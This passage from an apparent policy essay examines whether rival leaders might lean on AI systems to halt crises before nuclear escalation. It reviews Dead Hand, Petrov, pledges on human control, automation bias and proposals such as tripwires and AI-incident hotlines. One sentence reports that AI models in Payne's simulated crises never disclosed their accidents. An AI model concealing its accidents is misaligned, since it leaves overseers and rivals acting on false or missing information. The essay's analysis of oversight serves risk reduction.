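Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles without a driver by the time of Bindley's article, and eWeek's *Waymo's Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports a 96 per cent lower rate of injury crashes at intersections. This is strong evidence about ordinary driving but weaker evidence about how the cars will behave after a software change, since the older, more passive version drove some of those miles.

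A high average success rate can also hide failures in rare situations. Suppose an AI delegate halts 999 times in 1,000 in routine incidents but only half the time in a real crisis, and one incident in 1,000 is a real crisis. Its overall success rate would be about 99.85 per cent. A leader who relied on this figure would put the chance of the delegate failing to halt a runaway escalation at about one in 670, when in a real crisis it would be one in two.

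Counting only crises would avoid this mistake, but there are too few of them. If a halt had worked in all of ten similar and independent crises, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The rate could be higher still, because a rival who had watched the earlier crises might have learned how to defeat the halt, and the system's owner might since have changed the point at which it stops.

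Realistic practice can help. The Boeing's pilots had rehearsed TCAS alerts in a simulator, and they began to respond to the real one within about two seconds. The Tupolev's pilots had passed their TCAS tests and flown abroad with the system, but they had not trained with it in a simulator and, according to their airline, had never experienced a real alert. At the Zurich control centre, managers had for years let one controller rest on quiet nights while the other worked alone, and each night without an accident gave them another reason to think that one was enough.

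## What governments have delegated and promised

Rivals can rely on AI systems to stop a crisis only if both have given such systems a role in handling crises. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons. At least two of them, the United States and China, are also building AI into the conventional forces that would probably meet first in a crisis.

### Dead Hand and the officers who remained

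The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, also called Perimeter, to make sure it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, summarises how most accounts describe it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*:

1. The system detected signs of a nuclear attack.
2. It alerted the General Staff, the military high command, and waited for a response.
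3. If none came, it passed the authority to launch to local commanders.
4. It fired rockets that broadcast the launch order to officers on watch.

On this account, the system still could not launch the missiles without officers. Researchers disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

Dead Hand is a weak precedent for handing a crisis to AI, because it took over only when leaders no longer answered. It may even have given them a reason to wait, since a leader who is sure of retaliating later has less need to launch on an uncertain warning. In a related argument about AI, Horowitz says that states confident they could strike back after an attack have little reason to take risks with automation, while more vulnerable ones, such as North Korea or even Pakistan, may find it tempting.

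Human judgment was the safeguard in September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, recounts that the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the Americans would attack with so few and knew that the system was new and barely tested. He correctly treated the warning as false. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles. The military reprimanded him for not following protocol.

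Petrov prevented a possible disaster because he didn't trust the machine. If an AI system had done his job using the same satellite data, the warning and the check on it could have failed together, much as they did for the Patriot crew in 2003.

### What the pledges cover

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects this and similar commitments.

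| State | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use (2022, reaffirmed in 2026) |
| Britain | Human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control and involvement in all actions critical to decisions on nuclear use (2022, jointly with the United States and Britain) |
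| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (2024, jointly with the United States) |
| Russia | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement (2026) |
| India | Human control of decisions about nuclear weapons (2026) |
| Pakistan | Support for "meaningful human control", which it urges all nuclear states to endorse |

The list contains nothing from Israel or North Korea.

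The American commitment covers decisions to end nuclear use as well as to start it, so letting an AI system break off a nuclear exchange by itself would seem to violate it. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. None of the commitments in the table limits how far a leader may trust AI to stop a naval clash before anyone considers a nuclear strike.

Governments have done little to turn the pledges into rules. In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, Congress set a US policy that AI should not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions. But in July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no agreed definitions and no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to apply or enforce the principle. Russia opposes using terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, arguing that international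 law doesn't define them.

By the American account, President Donald Trump and Xi went further in November 2026. After they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Unlike the 2024 statement, this covers conventional operations. However, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work. Under the quoted wording, a president could still approve an operation, leave AI to run it and trust the AI to stop in time.

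Some governments may also break their promises. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that every nuclear power would keep AI out of launch decisions. They cite Dead Hand as a precedent and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind.

### AI around the nuclear decision

In March 2025 the head of US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, told senators that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. A year later his successor called AI "integral" to the command's mission because it helps analyse large amounts of data. Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, quotes the second statement as evidence of how quickly the military is adopting AI.

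Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures. But Shanahan, a general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, considers its use in neighbouring systems almost certain. It is hard to separate nuclear command systems from neighbouring ones, because the US Air Force alone has more than 100 systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could.

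AI already has a large role in conventional war. The defence analyst Singer (2026) describes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* how the United States, Israel and Iran all used it to track and select targets in their 2026 war. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. China's military is pursuing AI that advises commanders on rapid attacks, coordinates swarms of drones and combines data from many units. A study of more than 9,000 of its requests for AI projects found none about nuclear decisions.

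The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026 as a way to bring together and improve military drone operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command will develop autonomous and robotic capabilities across all the services and should start up in late 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months after the announcement, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

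Uncrewed ships and aircraft are a likely place for AI delegates, because they may have to act when their operators can't reach them. But a military command that organises drones is not evidence that the United States will let AI manage a crisis, let alone that a president would count on AI to stop one.

### Why leaders may refuse to delegate

Singer argues that no government is likely to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch. An enemy could manipulate the machine's data, and nobody can train it on past nuclear wars. Armed forces also have little need for such a machine, since most nuclear targets are large and planners choose them in advance. AI is more useful for finding mobile missile launchers.

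His main reason is political. Leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up the most important decision of their lives, and an elected leader who proposed doing so would probably lose office. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Singer thinks Biden and Xi found it easy to renounce AI control of launches because neither would ever have considered it.

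The argument is persuasive about launch, and much of it also applies to a halt. A president who won't let a machine start a war may also refuse to let one end a confrontation. Horowitz observes that leaders generally want to avoid limiting their own choices about escalation. They would therefore probably insist on being able to override the halt, making it least dependable when a leader is angry or believes that an attack is coming.

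Singer thinks autocrats are even less willing than elected leaders to give up important decisions. Horowitz thinks they may accept more dangerous uses of AI because they distrust their own officers, and AI would leave fewer people between the ruler and the weapons who could disobey. Both could be right about an AI delegate that follows its leader's instructions, because it would let a ruler keep the decision while bypassing the officers, including any like Petrov.

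### Reliance without handing over the launch

Most of the risk-taking in a crisis happens before anyone decides whether to launch. A president who keeps sole control of nuclear weapons can still let AI manage interceptions in a strait, depend on it to detect danger, or ask it when to stop escalating. Any of these could encourage the president to press the adversary harder.

Keeping the launch decision may make a leader more confident. Suppose a leader thinks a clash has a 20 per cent chance of running out of control and trusts an AI halt to stop nine in ten such escalations. The leader then sees a 2 per cent chance of uncontrolled escalation. If the leader also expects to choose nuclear war in only one in ten of those cases, the perceived risk of nuclear war falls to 0.2 per cent. But the rival can launch too. If the rival is equally likely to do so and decides independently, the risk is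 0.38 per cent, nearly twice as high, even if the halt works as well as the leader believes.

A leader might also rely on AI without knowing it. Shanahan warns that AI in intelligence and conventional systems may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders, who may be unaware that AI has shaped it. If a system misses a dangerous movement, the leader receives a reassuring report.

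Horowitz cites an experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitoring a task with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse than people without one. Those with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its bad advice even when other, fully reliable indicators contradicted it. A leader whose AI advises when to stop could make the first mistake by assuming it is safe to continue until the AI advises stopping.

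Leaders' trust in such systems will probably change over time. Horowitz describes three periods in the life of a technology. At first people expect too much of it. Then accidents and disappointments make them trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match its performance. Leaders' trust in an AI system to halt before catastrophe would follow the same pattern.

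Horowitz sees the greatest danger in the first period, when militaries may think AI gives them a surveillance advantage and so take more chances in a crisis. Reaching the third period requires experience, but leaders may never get experience with a halt because serious crises are rare. In the meantime, a little distrust may be useful, since a leader who underestimates how likely a halt is will take less risk than one who judges it correctly.

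Singer accepts much of this reply. He worries that overconfident people will misjudge AI, and he compares them with the leaders of 1914, who believed that railways and fast-firing artillery favoured the attacker. But those leaders expected to win quickly, which is different from expecting to stop safely. AI could encourage both beliefs, but evidence that it encourages expectations of a quick win does not show that it makes leaders expect to stop safely.

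### Whether governments present AI as a brake

None of the official statements quoted above presents AI as a means of stopping escalation. American commanders talk about faster decisions and better analysis, and the pledges treat AI as something that people must restrain. The closest argument comes from a think tank, Chatham House, where Messmer suggests that AI in early-warning systems could give leaders more time to decide and de-escalate, though the leaders would still be the ones to stop the escalation.

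This is a serious gap in the case that leaders will come to depend on a halt. It is weaker evidence about private plans, because a government has a reason to hide a halt that would make its threats less frightening. But a rival can't knowingly rely on a system it has never heard of. If two governments began to rely on each other's halts, their diplomacy or intelligence would probably show some trace of it.

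### Which proposals address mutual reliance

#### Pledges and firebreaks

Messmer would extend the Biden–Xi statement to all nuclear-armed states. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2025 urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that AI won't launch nuclear weapons by itself. Such pledges could help prevent a machine from launching by mistake. But they leave leaders free to rely on AI in every step before a launch, and might make those steps seem safer.

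Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, wants more than pledges. He proposes automatic "tripwires" or "firebreaks" in command systems, which would block nuclear use, or escalation towards it, unless a human approved. He would also keep warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority. Physical separation is the stronger protection because it works even when the software misclassifies events, whereas a tripwire must first detect escalation. Shanahan cautions that enforcing limits on what advanced AI agents do will be far harder than directing them towards a task.

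Of these proposals, the tripwire is most like an AI halt. It could prevent accidents, but as with an AI halt, a leader who knew about it might take more risks.

#### An agreement on autonomous incidents

Horowitz proposes an agreement modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, which used notification and information-sharing to keep naval encounters from escalating through misunderstanding. He credits that agreement with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. Under his proposal, governments would share information about autonomous systems they had deployed and tell each other about accidents.

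This would address a problem in Payne's simulated crises, where models never disclosed their accidents and rivals mistook those accidents for deliberate attacks. Horowitz notes that accidents involving software are particularly hard to prove accidental. He expects the agreement to work best in peacetime, because outsiders can't directly observe how autonomous a system is. In a crisis, a government might also call a deliberate attack an accident, so its rival would have reason to doubt even an honest notice.

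How the agreement affected leaders' confidence in their AI systems would depend on what governments reported. Regular reports of systems failing to stop would make leaders more cautious about their own. If governments mostly reported incidents that ended safely, leaders might trust their systems more than they should.

#### Shared testing

Washington and Beijing plan to exchange good practices for evaluating and testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Better methods would help each government find out how reliably its own AI systems stop short of catastrophe, and correct any excessive trust that they will, without revealing the point at which they stop.

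Governments could learn how two rival AI systems behave together only by testing them jointly, but few would want a rival to study how their system decides to stop. If both sides trained their systems to pass the same tests, the systems might also develop the same blind spots.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing for military decision-support and nuclear-adjacent systems. Human-factors tests examine how people use a machine, so unlike tests of the software alone, they could show whether commanders become bolder after being told that a system's halt works.

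#### Hotlines

In September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to official statements quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes reported that the channel was still being developed and was meant for serious incidents involving each country's AI models.

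A hotline could let one side explain that its AI had halted or that an apparent attack was a mistake. The other side would be more likely to believe this if the officials on the line already knew each other. In the title of *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) similarly call for Washington and Beijing to develop "a habit of talking". But as noted earlier, leaders may be more willing to let a crisis grow if they expect to settle it by telephone, so hotlines do not necessarily make peace more likely.

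#### Disclosure of stop points

Disclosure would address mutual reliance most directly, since each side would know what the other's AI was supposed to do. None of the proposals above includes it. Disclosure could calm two governments that both want to stop early, but if each hopes to outlast the other, it could start a race to commit to stopping late.

More modestly, each government could plan as if the rival's AI will not stop. Neither side would have to reveal its settings or trust the other's. In the worst case of the earlier example with two halts, this would cut the risk of catastrophe from 19 per cent to 9.5 per cent. That is still nearly twice the 5 per cent either leader would accept, because when both halts have to work, each leader would still be ignoring the chance that the rival's fails.
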